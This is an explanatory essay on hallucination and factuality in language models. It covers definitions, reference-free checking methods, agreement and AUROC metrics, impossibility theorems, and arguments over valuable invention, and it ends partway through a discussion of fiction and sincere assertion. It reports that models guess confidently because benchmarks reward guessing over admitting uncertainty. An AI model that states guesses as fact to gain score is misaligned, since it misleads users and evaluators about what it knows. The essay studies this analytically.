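# Factuality and hallucination in language models where no reference answer exists

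## The problem of checking claims without a reference answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce fluent text that is sometimes false. Researchers usually call false or unsupported output *hallucination*, and they use *factuality* for the degree to which a model's statements are true of the world. Most factuality tests ask a model a set of questions and count how many of its answers match the stored correct answers.

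*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives a textbook example in which a model names Jeddah, rather than Riyadh, as the capital of Saudi Arabia. A grader can catch this error without knowing any geography, by comparing the output with the stored answer "Riyadh". Many ordinary requests have no stored answer to compare against, such as those for a long biography, a forecast, a short story, or an answer to a question on which experts disagree.

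### What is missing in each case

*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) includes a reply that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model of the time, produced when asked for information about Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-learning researcher at New York University. In a few lines, the reply claimed that Cho was a former Go champion at Google/DeepMind, had senior roles at two conferences and committee seats at three more, had worked on half a dozen kinds of model, and had won three prizes. People know the facts of Cho's career, but nobody has a list prepared in advance that covers every claim in the reply. A stored biography might give his employer and his prizes, but it probably wouldn't include whether he ever played Go. Shuster and colleagues found out which statements were false by asking Cho himself. Few checkers can do that, so they usually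 split the text into single statements and search for evidence on each. This doesn't work for statements of opinion, such as the reply's claim that Cho is the most intelligent person on Earth, "at least in my humble opinion".

Searching does not help to check a forecast, because the answer does not exist yet. In the spring of 2020, no document could confirm whether a COVID-19 vaccine would be ready that year. Regulators in Britain and the United States authorised one that December, which gave the question a reference answer. Open research questions also lack a reference answer, but nobody knows when they will have one, and some may never have one. In the meantime, a checker can look at indirect signs of truth, such as whether the model gives the same answer when someone repeats the question or whether its output expresses any doubt, though a model can answer consistently and without doubt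 and still be wrong.

A disputed question has the opposite problem, because it has many proposed answers and no authority to choose among them. Historians have proposed many causes for the fall of the western Roman Empire, and a test that stores one of them as correct measures whether the model sides with a particular school. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, want test designers to specify a "conflict policy", a rule for which source prevails when sources contradict each other. Such a rule is easy to write for two databases with different dates, but where experts disagree, the rule is simply the test designer's decision. Asking the model to describe the dispute removes part of the difficulty, since who holds which view is a matter of record, but the model then answers a different question.

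A short story cannot be checked against outside facts. If the plot needs a lighthouse in Kansas, including one is not an error, whatever an atlas shows. The lighthouse may still contradict an earlier part of the story or the user's request, so a checker can use the story itself as the standard. But someone must still decide whether to judge a claim against the text or the real world. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and then asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Researchers who work on summaries might call this a hallucination because the reply contradicts the text, while those who work on general question answering might not, because the reply is true.

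Real requests mix these cases. A historical novel puts invented servants in Napoleon's actual household, and a biography of a living politician will include disputed claims and perhaps a forecast. A method that works for checking one sentence can be useless for the next. For example, a search engine can't verify the forecast, and waiting to see what happens, which would settle the forecast, doesn't help with the novel.

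### Claims, reference answers, factuality and faithfulness

A *claim* is one statement in a model's output that could be true or false on its own. The sentence "Cho co-chaired NIPS 2014 and ICML 2015" contains two claims, one per conference, and one may be true while the other is false. Liu and colleagues warn against dropping hedges when splitting text into claims. If "X is likely true" is shortened to "X is true" and X turns out to be false, a cautious guess becomes a false claim.

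A *reference answer* is a stored answer that graders treat as correct, such as "Riyadh". Graders can use it to check only the information it contains. Alansari and Luqman describe a question about the author of *Pride and Prejudice*. A model gives the right name and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be accurate, but graders cannot use the reference answer to check it because that answer contains no date. The quiz question therefore raises the same problem as the biography, on a smaller scale.

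The survey *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) defines *factuality* as a model's ability to generate content "consistent with factual information and world knowledge". *Faithfulness* is whether a given text supports the claim. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of summaries, illustrates the difference with the true claim "water is odorless". If the source passage includes the claim that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odorless is factual but unfaithful, while one that repeats the passage's error is faithful but false. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) point to earlier work that treated the input text itself as the "fact", so that the two terms meant the same thing.

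### How "hallucination" lost its source text

The word "hallucination" was used in text processing before neural networks succeeded with language. In his 1982 Cambridge doctoral work, *Automatic summarising of English texts*, Tait described a fault in FRUMP, an early text-parsing program. He called it a "hallucination of matches", in a passage quoted by Pearson (2024) in *Why “Hallucination”?*. The program found the text it expected, whatever the input contained. Tait would have preferred no analysis at all to a wrong one that carried no warning. Image researchers separately adopted the word for something useful, filling in detail such as the extra pixels that turn a blurry face into a sharp one.

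The current use of "hallucination" comes mostly from machine translation. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) applied the term to translations "completely untethered from the source material". *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) gives an example. The German sentence is about how rigorous inspections must be to detect something, but the English output begins "blood alone moves the wheel of history" and goes on to the privilege of fighting. A reader can see the error by comparing the output with the German sentence, without checking whether the output is true.

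A summary can stay on topic and still contain things the document lacks. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles and counted any stretch of words that the article did not support as a hallucination. It distinguished two kinds. An *intrinsic hallucination* combines material from the document wrongly. For example, one article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for London mayor and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan, and one system's summary called Khan a former mayor. An *extrinsic hallucination* adds something from outside the document, such as the first name "Nigel" for Goldsmith. Extrinsic additions can be true. The article never gave the year of the election, but one system correctly supplied 2016, as did the journalist who wrote the BBC's own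 summary.

Ji and colleagues defined the two terms differently, and later authors have largely followed them. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. If a source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. If the source discusses the prospects for a COVID-19 vaccine without mentioning China, a summary's claim that China has already started clinical trials is extrinsic. The two sets of definitions classify some cases differently. Another system called Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate", which the article does not confirm. Maynez and colleagues classed this as intrinsic because the system had built the phrase from the article's own material, but it looks extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition.

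Around 2021, writers began to define hallucination without reference to a source document. Shuster and colleagues cite Maynez and colleagues for the "well known" problem of hallucination, but they describe it as "plausible looking statements that are factually incorrect", and their example, the Cho biography, had no source document. That July, *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021), Facebook AI Research's announcement of a chatbot, explained the word in passing as confidently stating incorrect information. Pearson mentions an earlier use in this sense, a 2015 blog post in which Andrej Karpathy, later a founding member of OpenAI, applied the word to web addresses that a model had made up.

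The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) defines both senses of hallucination. A "closed domain" hallucination occurs when the user restricts the model to the information in a given text and the model adds something extra. An "open domain" hallucination is a confident false statement about the world "without reference to any particular input context". To measure the open-domain kind, OpenAI collected outputs that had drawn complaints about accuracy, reviewed them, and built a set of facts to check against "where it was possible to do so", which suggests that some outputs could not be checked this way.

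In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) justified the wider sense of "hallucination" on the grounds that language models now work as open-ended systems and their errors are mostly errors of fact. Their category of factuality hallucination includes both false claims and claims that nobody can verify. One example is the statement that construction of the Eiffel Tower led to the extinction of the Parisian tiger, an animal for which there is no evidence. Read literally, this definition would also count an honest forecast as a hallucination.

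This widening left checkers without a second text to compare with the output. A checker of translations has the German sentence beside the English one, and a checker of summaries has the article, but a claim about the world comes with no document of its own. Someone has to choose an encyclopedia or a database to check it against, and that choice partly determines which claims count as false. When Maynez and colleagues also wanted to know whether the unsupported parts of their summaries were true, they had to give their annotators Wikipedia and Google Search so that they could research the claims. Ji and colleagues describe research on question answering as treating world knowledge as the "source", but world knowledge is not a text that anyone can open. Some recent papers try to define hallucination relative to a source again. *HalluLens* (2025) judges extrinsic hallucination against the model's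 training data, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reserves the word for a mismatch with the evidence the model should have used, leaving factuality to be judged against an outside authority.

### Tools for judging without an answer key

*Sampling* means asking a model the same question several times. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment and usually picks one partly at random, so repeated answers can differ. If ten answers about the Saudi capital all contain Riyadh, the answer is at least not a new guess each time. Ten different birth dates for Cho would suggest that each one is a guess, though ten different answers to a request for a short story don't indicate a problem. A model can also repeat one mistake ten times, and Alansari and Luqman list confident errors as a weakness of methods that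 rely on a model's own uncertainty.

Comparing answers requires recognising the same meaning in different words. An *entailment model* classifies a pair of texts by whether the first entails the second (if the first is true, the second must be), contradicts it, or is neutral. These labels closely fit Ji and colleagues' scheme, with contradiction corresponding to intrinsic hallucination and neutrality to extrinsic. To compare two sampled answers, a researcher can run the model in both directions and treat the answers as equivalent if each entails the other.

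Maynez and colleagues built an entailment model from BERT, a Google language model, and a public collection of sentence pairs. They then applied it to whole articles and their summaries, though they conceded that it was not optimal for this use. They called the resulting measure "reference-less" because it doesn't need a human-written summary for comparison, but it still needs the article. It is also easy to game. A system that merely copies an article's first sentence will score very well, because the article always entails that sentence.

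An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades output. The researcher writes a prompt containing the question, the answer, the criteria and sometimes evidence, and the model returns a verdict or a score. OpenAI used GPT-4 to check for closed-domain hallucinations "zero-shot", meaning with no worked examples in the prompt. If the prompt includes a source passage, the judge can compare the answer with it. Otherwise, the judge can rely only on what it learned in training, and it may share the errors of the model it is grading.

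Researchers usually test a judge by how often it agrees with people, and raw agreement flatters. Suppose two graders each label 90% of claims true, entirely at random. They will agree about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If p_o is the share of cases on which the graders agree and p_e the share that chance alone would produce, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

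A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two graders would agree on 82 claims in 100 by chance and actually agree on 84, their kappa is 0.02/0.18, or about 0.11, so their agreement is only slightly better than chance. Kappa doesn't measure whether the graders are right. Graders who share a misconception will score high, and careful experts may score low on a disputed question.

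Other methods give each answer a score, such as how widely the sampled answers vary, that is meant to be higher for false answers. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the score separates false answers from correct ones without fixing a cut-off. For every possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of false answers that the method flags against the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen false answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. Suppose two false answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The false answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one false and one correct answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

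Computing an AUROC requires knowing which answers are false. Researchers therefore tend to test methods meant for questions without reference answers on questions that have them, such as naming a country's capital. The resulting scores don't measure how well the methods work on forecasts or disputed questions.

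## Definitions of hallucination and the truth each one assumes

Every formal definition of hallucination compares a model's output with a stand-in for the truth. The choice of stand-in hardly matters when the question is the capital of Saudi Arabia, because an encyclopedia, the model's training data and a list of stored answers all give Riyadh, but it matters a great deal for a forecast, a disputed question or a short story. Four recent definitions use different stand-ins, so the same reply can be a hallucination under one and not under another.

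### One correct output for every prompt

The simplest stand-in for truth is a function, a rule that assigns exactly one output to each input. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use one to prove that no language model can avoid hallucination altogether. They imagine a "formal world" with a ground-truth function f, where f(s) is "the only correct output" for the prompt s. A trained model is also a function, h, and it is wrong on s if h(s) ≠ f(s). Xu and colleagues call the model hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, it is wrong on at least one prompt, even if it is right on infinitely many others.

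Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on are all the models in some family, at every stage of their training, and s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are all possible prompts. Then f can be chosen so that, for every i, f(sᵢ) differs from the output of hᵢ on sᵢ. Every model therefore disagrees with f on at least one prompt. Each model fails infinitely often if f(sᵢ) instead differs from the outputs of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ on sᵢ. This rules out only finitely many strings, so a suitable one always exists, and each model hₖ is wrong on sₖ and on every later prompt. The argument covers any family of models that a program can list, which includes all existing models.

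The proof starts with a list of models and constructs a truth, f, that none of them matches. It does not show that models must get wrong a truth people care about, such as the facts of geography. Because f is computable, some program outside the list reproduces it perfectly. Xu and colleagues also prove that for any family of computable truths that a program can list, there is a model that can learn each of them without error from a finite number of examples. They do show that failure is certain on a few specific tasks if the model's computing time is limited. One such task is to list every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, since the list doubles in length with each extra letter. The definition suits these tasks because they have one right answer.

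A request for a short story has no single correct answer. The function f would still have to map the request to one story, and every other story would count as a hallucination, even a copy with one comma moved. This fits poorly with the paper's appendix, which describes unpredictable output as welcome in literature and design.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) repairs the definition by replacing f(s) with a set of acceptable outputs. A model hallucinates if its output falls outside the set. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, uses nearly the same definition and notes that the set may have many members when a question is open-ended. The survey concedes that this definition compares strings, not meanings, so a correct answer would still count as a hallucination if its exact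 wording were not in the set.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that the inevitability theorem survives this change, but every set in their proof has only one member, so the proof does not cover a request for a story, which has many acceptable outputs. The argument does extend to larger sets. Let the acceptable outputs for prompt number i be all strings except those that the first i models produce for it. Each set is then infinite, and every model still fails on infinitely many prompts. But this standard depends on what the models write, whereas people who judge stories set their standard without consulting the models' outputs. If some program can produce one acceptable story for each request, that program counts as a language model under the definition, and it never hallucinates. The theorem therefore shows only that no model can be right under every conceivable standard of truth, and it leaves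 open how a model will do under any particular one.

The theorem also gives no error rate. Suppose users send prompt 1 half the time, prompt 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, halving at each step. A model that fails on every prompt from 21 onwards fails on infinitely many, but users would see a failure only about once in a million requests. Suzuki and colleagues prove that the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily small, whatever the standard, given enough training examples with acceptable answers. Their proof uses a program that memorises the examples and returns a blank for anything else, which can require an enormous amount of data. They offer the proof only to show that computability theory does not explain the errors people meet in practice.

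Someone must still know which training answers are acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues discuss the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets. For them, an acceptable reply is that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute it. This reply is acceptable because mathematicians have proved it. For most open questions, the equivalent reply is "nobody knows yet", which stops being acceptable once somebody finds the answer, and Suzuki and colleagues set aside changes over time.

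### Guessing when unsure

Xu and colleagues remark that a model that never answers never hallucinates. Their own definition contradicts this, because "I don't know" is a string that usually differs from the correct output, f(s). If refusals don't count as errors, the argument that hallucination is inevitable changes. OpenAI's web page *Why language models hallucinate* lists inevitability among common misconceptions, on the grounds that models "can abstain when uncertain". The page summarises a paper of the same title, in which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, count "I don't know" as a valid response, and explain why models guess instead.

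Kalai and colleagues' explanation is that most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. Of the ten popular tests they examined, one gave partial credit for admitting ignorance and the rest gave none.

They propose to tell the model, in the prompt, what a mistake will cost. The test designer chooses a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

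p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile only if this is greater than zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) turns the condition into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and adding pt to both sides leaves p > t. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds. The revised version, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), has the correct figure.

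The *Nature* version adds an experiment with four models on 4,326 short factual questions. As a safeguard, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers were inconsistent. When the prompt contained no scoring rule, the safeguard reduced every model's accuracy, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61%. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard improved every model's score, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better never answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so these results may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

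All 4,326 questions have reference answers, and the scoring rule cannot work without them. When asked for a forecast, a model can still follow the instruction to answer only if it is confident enough, and graders can award the points once the outcome is known. But graders could never award points for an answer about the fall of the western Roman Empire.

Biographies raise a different difficulty because Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains even one falsehood. If a biography makes twenty independent claims and a model is 95% sure of each, the model has about a 36% chance of getting them all right. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, it should refuse to write the biography, although it should answer a separate question about any one of the claims. Kalai and colleagues agree that it would be natural to measure degrees of hallucination in such cases.

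They exempt fiction that a user has asked for, but their mathematics has little to say about it anyway. They prove that a model fresh from learning to predict text, before any further training, must produce errors at a rate of at least

2 × (misclassification rate) − (number of valid responses ÷ number of erroneous responses) − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model's own probabilities fail to separate valid responses from erroneous ones, and δ is a measure of poor calibration that is usually small. A stranger's birthday has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of valid to erroneous responses is tiny. For a short story, valid responses may far outnumber erroneous ones. If there are at least twice as many valid responses as erroneous ones, the bound cannot exceed zero and gives no information.

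Liu and colleagues reply that better calibration does not give a model knowledge it lacks. In their example, an agent (a model that acts on web pages) fails to detect a page's "Submit" button. A well-calibrated agent would say that it doesn't know how to complete the task, which avoids a false statement, but the task would still fail. Treating hallucination as guessing also leaves out misconceptions that are common in the text a model learned from. The model may repeat these without guessing, stating them with full confidence however the user words the question.

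### Consistency with the training data

*HalluLens*, a 2025 benchmark, defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data, and treats falsehood about the world as a separate problem of factuality. Under this definition, a misconception copied faithfully from the training data is not a hallucination. Similarly, a model whose training ended before an election may name the previous president. Its answer is false but matches the training data, so the model is out of date, not hallucinating. The distinction is useful to developers because the two faults need different repairs. New data would correct the president's name, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a model from inventing things that no text contained.

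Other writers merge the two standards again. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) describes extrinsic hallucination as output "inconsistent with training data or reality". The out-of-date answer is consistent with the training data but not with reality.

A standard based on training data can also classify true statements as hallucinations. Li and colleagues use the term "procedural hallucination" for a response in which every statement is true but none has support in the training data. They want to catch answers that are right by luck, since the model may not be lucky again. But their formula also counts some correct inferences as hallucinations, because it checks each statement against one training text at a time. For example, if one document gives a sculptor's year of birth and another gives her year of death, a model that correctly works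 out her age at death has stated something that neither document supports alone.

Training data is a poor guide to forecasts. Texts from before 2020 described vaccines that took years to develop, so a model that forecast a COVID-19 vaccine within the year would have contradicted its training data and been right. The data contains support for every school of historians on the fall of the Roman Empire, so nearly any familiar cause is consistent with some of it. For a short story, the useful half of the definition is consistency with the input, which includes the user's request. Outsiders also usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data, so they have to assume that it included some public source, such as Wikipedia, and check against that.

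### A stated reference world

Liu and colleagues want every test designer to write down a standard of truth, rather than choosing one for them. Under their definition, the designer specifies a *reference world*, which is whatever determines what is true, such as a document, a database or the state of a game. The designer also specifies a *view function*, which selects the part of that world that is relevant to the request and visible to the model, and a conflict policy for sources that disagree. Together, these determine a *truth function*, which labels each claim in the output true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

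One of their examples shows why they separate the reference world from the view. A model has no documents to consult and generates the reply that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The view is empty, but the reference world still contains the official record, which lists Jon Fosse as the winner, so the reply is a hallucination.

The conflict policy matters most when a user's text conflicts with outside facts, as in the Sherlock Holmes example, where the reply contradicts the address in the user's text. In another example, the user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. According to a document retrieved by a search, Freedonia is a fictional country from the 1933 Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup* and has no real capital. The model replies that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million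 people. Liu and colleagues label these claims only under the policy that the retrieved document prevails. The verdicts under the opposite policy come from applying their definition.

| Claim in the reply | If the user's text prevails | If outside facts prevail |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes is a fictional character | Unknown | True |
| Holmes has no real address | False | True |
| **Verdict on the Holmes reply** | **Hallucination** | **No hallucination** |
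| The capital of Freedonia is Freedstadt | Unknown | False |
| Freedstadt is on the eastern coast | Unknown | False |
| Freedonia has two million people | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Verdict on the Freedonia reply** | **No hallucination** | **Hallucination** |

If the user's text takes precedence, both verdicts reverse. The accurate reply about Holmes becomes a hallucination, while the invented capital does not count as one because nothing in the user's question contradicts it. A definition that counts only false claims will miss any invention that the reference world neither confirms nor contradicts. Huang and colleagues' wider category would include such inventions because it also covers unverifiable claims.

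Liu and colleagues judge two claims about Freedonia in the same reply by different standards. They label the claim about its capital false, judging it against the real world, where a fictional country has no capital. By the same reasoning it has no real population either, but they label the population claim unknown because nobody knows the population in the world of the film.

This definition otherwise works for fiction, because the story can serve as its own reference world. In the Kansas lighthouse story, the keeper's age is unknown until the story gives it. Liu and colleagues prefer worlds with complete rules, such as chess, where a program can label every claim, and they built the HalluWorld benchmark on that principle.

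Forecasts count as unknown. Liu and colleagues would exclude "X is likely true" as too vague to judge but accept "X is 70% likely to be true" as a falsifiable statement. However, a single outcome can't falsify it, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. A grader would need many such forecasts to check whether about 70% came true.

The main objection to this approach is that it names the missing standard without supplying it. The term "reference world" doesn't give anyone a way to check a claim about why Rome fell. Liu and colleagues accept that questions about the world at large have no complete reference world, and that conflict policies can be subjective. They answer that a test designer should build a "bounded, task-specific, and versioned" reference world, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. The test then measures consistency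 with a named source and no longer claims to measure absolute truth. They argue that existing tests already depend on such choices, and that readers cannot interpret the results unless the choices are stated. For example, a report that a method "reduces hallucinations by 40%" might refer to summaries that stick to their source, and the same method might make answers about the world less accurate.

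This answer works for reporting results. If a designer states that one school of historians prevails, others can repeat the test and get the same labels, though the school is no more likely to be right. Designers also need to state the version of each source, because the size of the reference world affects the score. Adding consistent documents can turn an unknown claim into a true or false one, but it can't make a false claim true, so the number of false claims in a fixed reply can't fall. A short encyclopedia entry on Kyunghyun Cho would probably leave the claim that he was a Go champion unknown, while a full biography might make it false. A later version of the same source can likewise settle a forecast.

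## Arguments over whether invented content is an error

Kalai and colleagues exclude fiction that a user requested from their definition of hallucination, and Liu and colleagues treat a story as its own reference world. Neither choice explains why an invented lighthouse keeper is acceptable but an invented prize in Kyunghyun Cho's biography is not. One answer is that hallucination means error, so invention that someone wanted does not count. Other writers accept that creative work can contain hallucinations and defend some of them. Philosophers have offered two more answers, one based on how a speaker presents a sentence and the other on whether a language model has any concern for truth.

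### Hallucination as error by definition

A model that writes about a lighthouse in Kansas because the story needs one has not hallucinated, just as a poet who misspells a word on purpose has not made a typing error. The case for excluding fiction from the definition of hallucination is mostly practical. Developers publish hallucination rates and try to lower them. If the rate counted fiction, it would rise whenever users asked for more stories, and a developer could lower it by training the model to refuse to write them.

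Applying this rule requires knowing what the user wanted, which may not be clear from the output alone. The lighthouse paragraph would be an error in a reply to someone planning a holiday. Many requests are ambiguous. A user who asks for material for a talk about lighthouses may or may not want a made-up anecdote, and she may decide only after reading it. If her later approval determines whether the anecdote is a hallucination, a false one that she likes and repeats as true would not count, even though the word is meant to cover such cases.

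The rule also conflicts with older usage. Maynez and colleagues counted every unsupported addition to a summary as a hallucination, even a true one such as the correct year of the London election. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) cites later work in which some hallucinations in summaries were factual and could improve the text. Anyone who uses "hallucination" to mean unfaithfulness to the source can therefore call some hallucinations harmless without contradiction.

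Redefining the word also leaves open whether the same tendencies in a model produce both false biographies and good stories. Sui and colleagues cite several authors who expect a trade-off between creativity and accuracy. If those authors are right, training a model to invent less in biographies may also make its stories duller, however the word is defined.

### Defences of valuable hallucination

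Writers who defend hallucination disagree about what makes it valuable. In *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2024) value it for creativity, meaning ideas that are both novel and useful. They compare hallucinations that depart from known facts with Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy, which scholars at first dismissed as a factual error. They compare hallucinations that depart from instructions with Alexander Fleming's accidental discovery of penicillin.

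Neither Copernicus nor Fleming is an example of a valuable falsehood. The Earth does go round the Sun, and Copernicus worked out his system from observations and calculations. Fleming's dish was contaminated by accident, but he accurately described what he saw in it. The two cases support only the weaker conclusion that people should be patient with claims that look wrong at the time.

Jiang and colleagues also divide creative work into a divergent phase, which produces many unusual ideas, and a convergent phase, which assesses and refines them. Much of the value then depends on the convergent phase, and the ideas people remember are mostly those that survived it. They list standard tests of divergent thinking, which score the number of responses, their rarity, the number of categories they cover and their level of detail, so a list of invented journal articles could score well on all four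 measures.

Sui and colleagues compare hallucination to *confabulation*, which in medicine means producing a false memory without intending to deceive. They use the word for a tendency to turn the available information into a consistent story, inventing details where the information runs out. They see value in this tendency because people rely on stories to make sense of events and explain them to others, and they worry that removing it from a model would remove part of the model's ability to communicate. To support the comparison, they measure how story-like hallucinated replies are.

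They cite research showing that compelling stories often persuade people better than structured arguments, particularly about health care. But this means a false story about a treatment may do more damage than the same falsehood in a list. True stories can also be coherent and easy to follow, so these benefits justify falsehood only if a model cannot tell good stories without it.

Chen and Wang (2025), in *Valuable Hallucinations*, want ideas that someone could put into practice. They define valuable hallucinations as "realizable but non-realistic propositions", which are not true now but could become true. If p is the set of propositions that hold in reality and q the set of propositions that people could realise, then

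valuable hallucinations = ¬p ∩ q

These are the propositions that are in q but not in p. One of Chen and Wang's examples is a set of drawings for a building that does not exist but could. Another is a model's answer to a request to explain the use of "CCCC formulas" in chemistry. The answer expanded the letters as concentration, composition, cross-interaction and curvature. The scientific literature contains no such formulas, but Chen and Wang count the answer as valuable because it is internally consistent and might inspire research.

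That answer combines an idea with a false claim. A chemist might find it worthwhile to relate those four quantities, but chemists do not already have formulas of this name. The inspiration comes only from the idea, which the model could have offered as a suggestion. The architectural drawings don't have this flaw, because drawing a proposed building does not amount to claiming that it exists.

Chen and Wang suggest that human raters should rank answers without hallucinations first, valuable hallucinations second and other hallucinations last. They do not recommend more hallucination, but they tried to raise the share that is valuable. They tested Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 450 questions from HalluQA, a test with many misleading questions. The model answered once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that asked for its reasoning, its confidence and supporting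 information. With the second prompt, the number of hallucinations fell from 124 to 101, and the share that the researchers judged valuable rose from 6.45% to 7.92%. The number of valuable ones was eight both times, so the share rose only because there were fewer worthless hallucinations.

In *Purposefully Induced Psychosis (PIP)*, Pilcher and Tütüncü (2025) value surprise in a model's output. They trained a small Llama model from Meta on 5,000 examples of metaphorical and surreal writing and connected it to a headset that displays its inventions as three-dimensional objects. In one training example, the question is what a supernova tastes like, and the answer includes "sweet with creation, fiery with destruction". Ten early users tried the system, and some said its odd replies pushed them to rethink their ideas. Pilcher and Tütüncü report no measurements and no comparison with an ordinary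 model asked for surreal writing, so the users' comments do not show that the training helped.

Pilcher and Tütüncü call such outputs "consensual lies" and compare them to stage magic, where the audience agrees to be fooled. Few people would take the supernova answer as astronomy, so it needs few safeguards. Pilcher and Tütüncü are more concerned about settings where the purpose is less obvious. They propose clear labels and a switch between an "Imaginative Mode" and a "Factual Mode", and they warn that accepting invention in one setting could weaken trust in another.

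### Wanting a false claim and wanting an untested one

These defences conflate two kinds of request. A teacher who asks for three wrong options for a multiple-choice question wants false claims, and a true one would spoil the question. A chemist who asks for new battery materials wants untested claims and hopes that some are true. If a colleague shows that one of the materials cannot work, she drops it. She accepts the risk of falsehood because nobody can yet tell the good ideas from the bad ones. A novelist's request fits neither kind, because novelists usually don't care whether an invented servant happens to match a real person.

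Chen and Wang's formula does not fit the chemist's request. Suppose the model suggests that a certain compound conducts ions well, and later experiments confirm it. The compound already had that property when the model made the suggestion, so the claim was already in p and is not a valuable hallucination by their definition. The formula suits plans that people can make real, such as the building, but it leaves out true hypotheses, which are the best possible result of scientific brainstorming.

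The two requests also need different grading. For the teacher, a grader can check that all three options are false. For the chemist, a grader can check that no suggestion contradicts established results and that the model presents each one as untested. "This compound may conduct ions well" is a fair suggestion, while "experiments have shown that this compound conducts ions well" is false if nobody has done the experiments.

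### Sincere and pretended assertion

Those two sentences differ partly in their *speech act*, the philosophers' term for what someone does in saying something, such as asserting, asking or promising. The American philosopher John Searle applied the idea to fiction in a 1975 article, "The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse". On his account, people who assert something commit themselves to its truth. They must believe it and be able to give evidence or reasons for it, and it must not already be obvious to both speaker and listener. All these rules apply to a newspaper reporter.

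Searle contrasts the reporter with Iris Murdoch, who begins a novel with a second lieutenant pottering in a Dublin garden in April 1916. Murdoch doesn't have to believe that the man existed or produce evidence for him. Searle says she is pretending to make assertions, without intending to deceive anyone, and that conventions shared by writers and readers suspend the usual rules. The words keep their ordinary meanings, and the author's intention makes the text fiction, not anything in the text itself. The same sentence could therefore be a mistake in a newspaper and acceptable in a novel.

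Searle holds that a novel can still contain factual errors. If Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson travelled from Baker Street to Paddington Station by a geographically impossible route, he writes, Conan Doyle would have blundered, although he made no mistake by inventing Dr Watson. The stories are set in the real London, and a genre is defined partly by how much of the real world its authors undertake to get right.

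It is unclear that a language model can intend to pretend, so applying this account to one raises the problem of whose intention counts. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 statement of the values and character it wants its Claude models to have, Askell and Carlsmith rely on what both sides of a conversation know. The document's honesty norms apply to *sincere assertions*, in which Claude puts a claim forward as true in its own voice, but not to *performative assertions*, which both sides know are not a direct expression of the speaker's own views.

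Under this rule, Claude is not lying if a user asks it to brainstorm, list counterarguments or write a persuasive essay, even if the content differs from its considered view, though it might add a caveat. The same goes for playing a role, or for telling a lie at the user's request. Askell and Carlsmith also say Claude can explain what a tarot card means to tarot readers without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, because the context makes the framework clear and the user can always ask Claude about tarot's predictive power. They advise more care with alternative medicine because of the possible harm, not because the answer would be dishonest.

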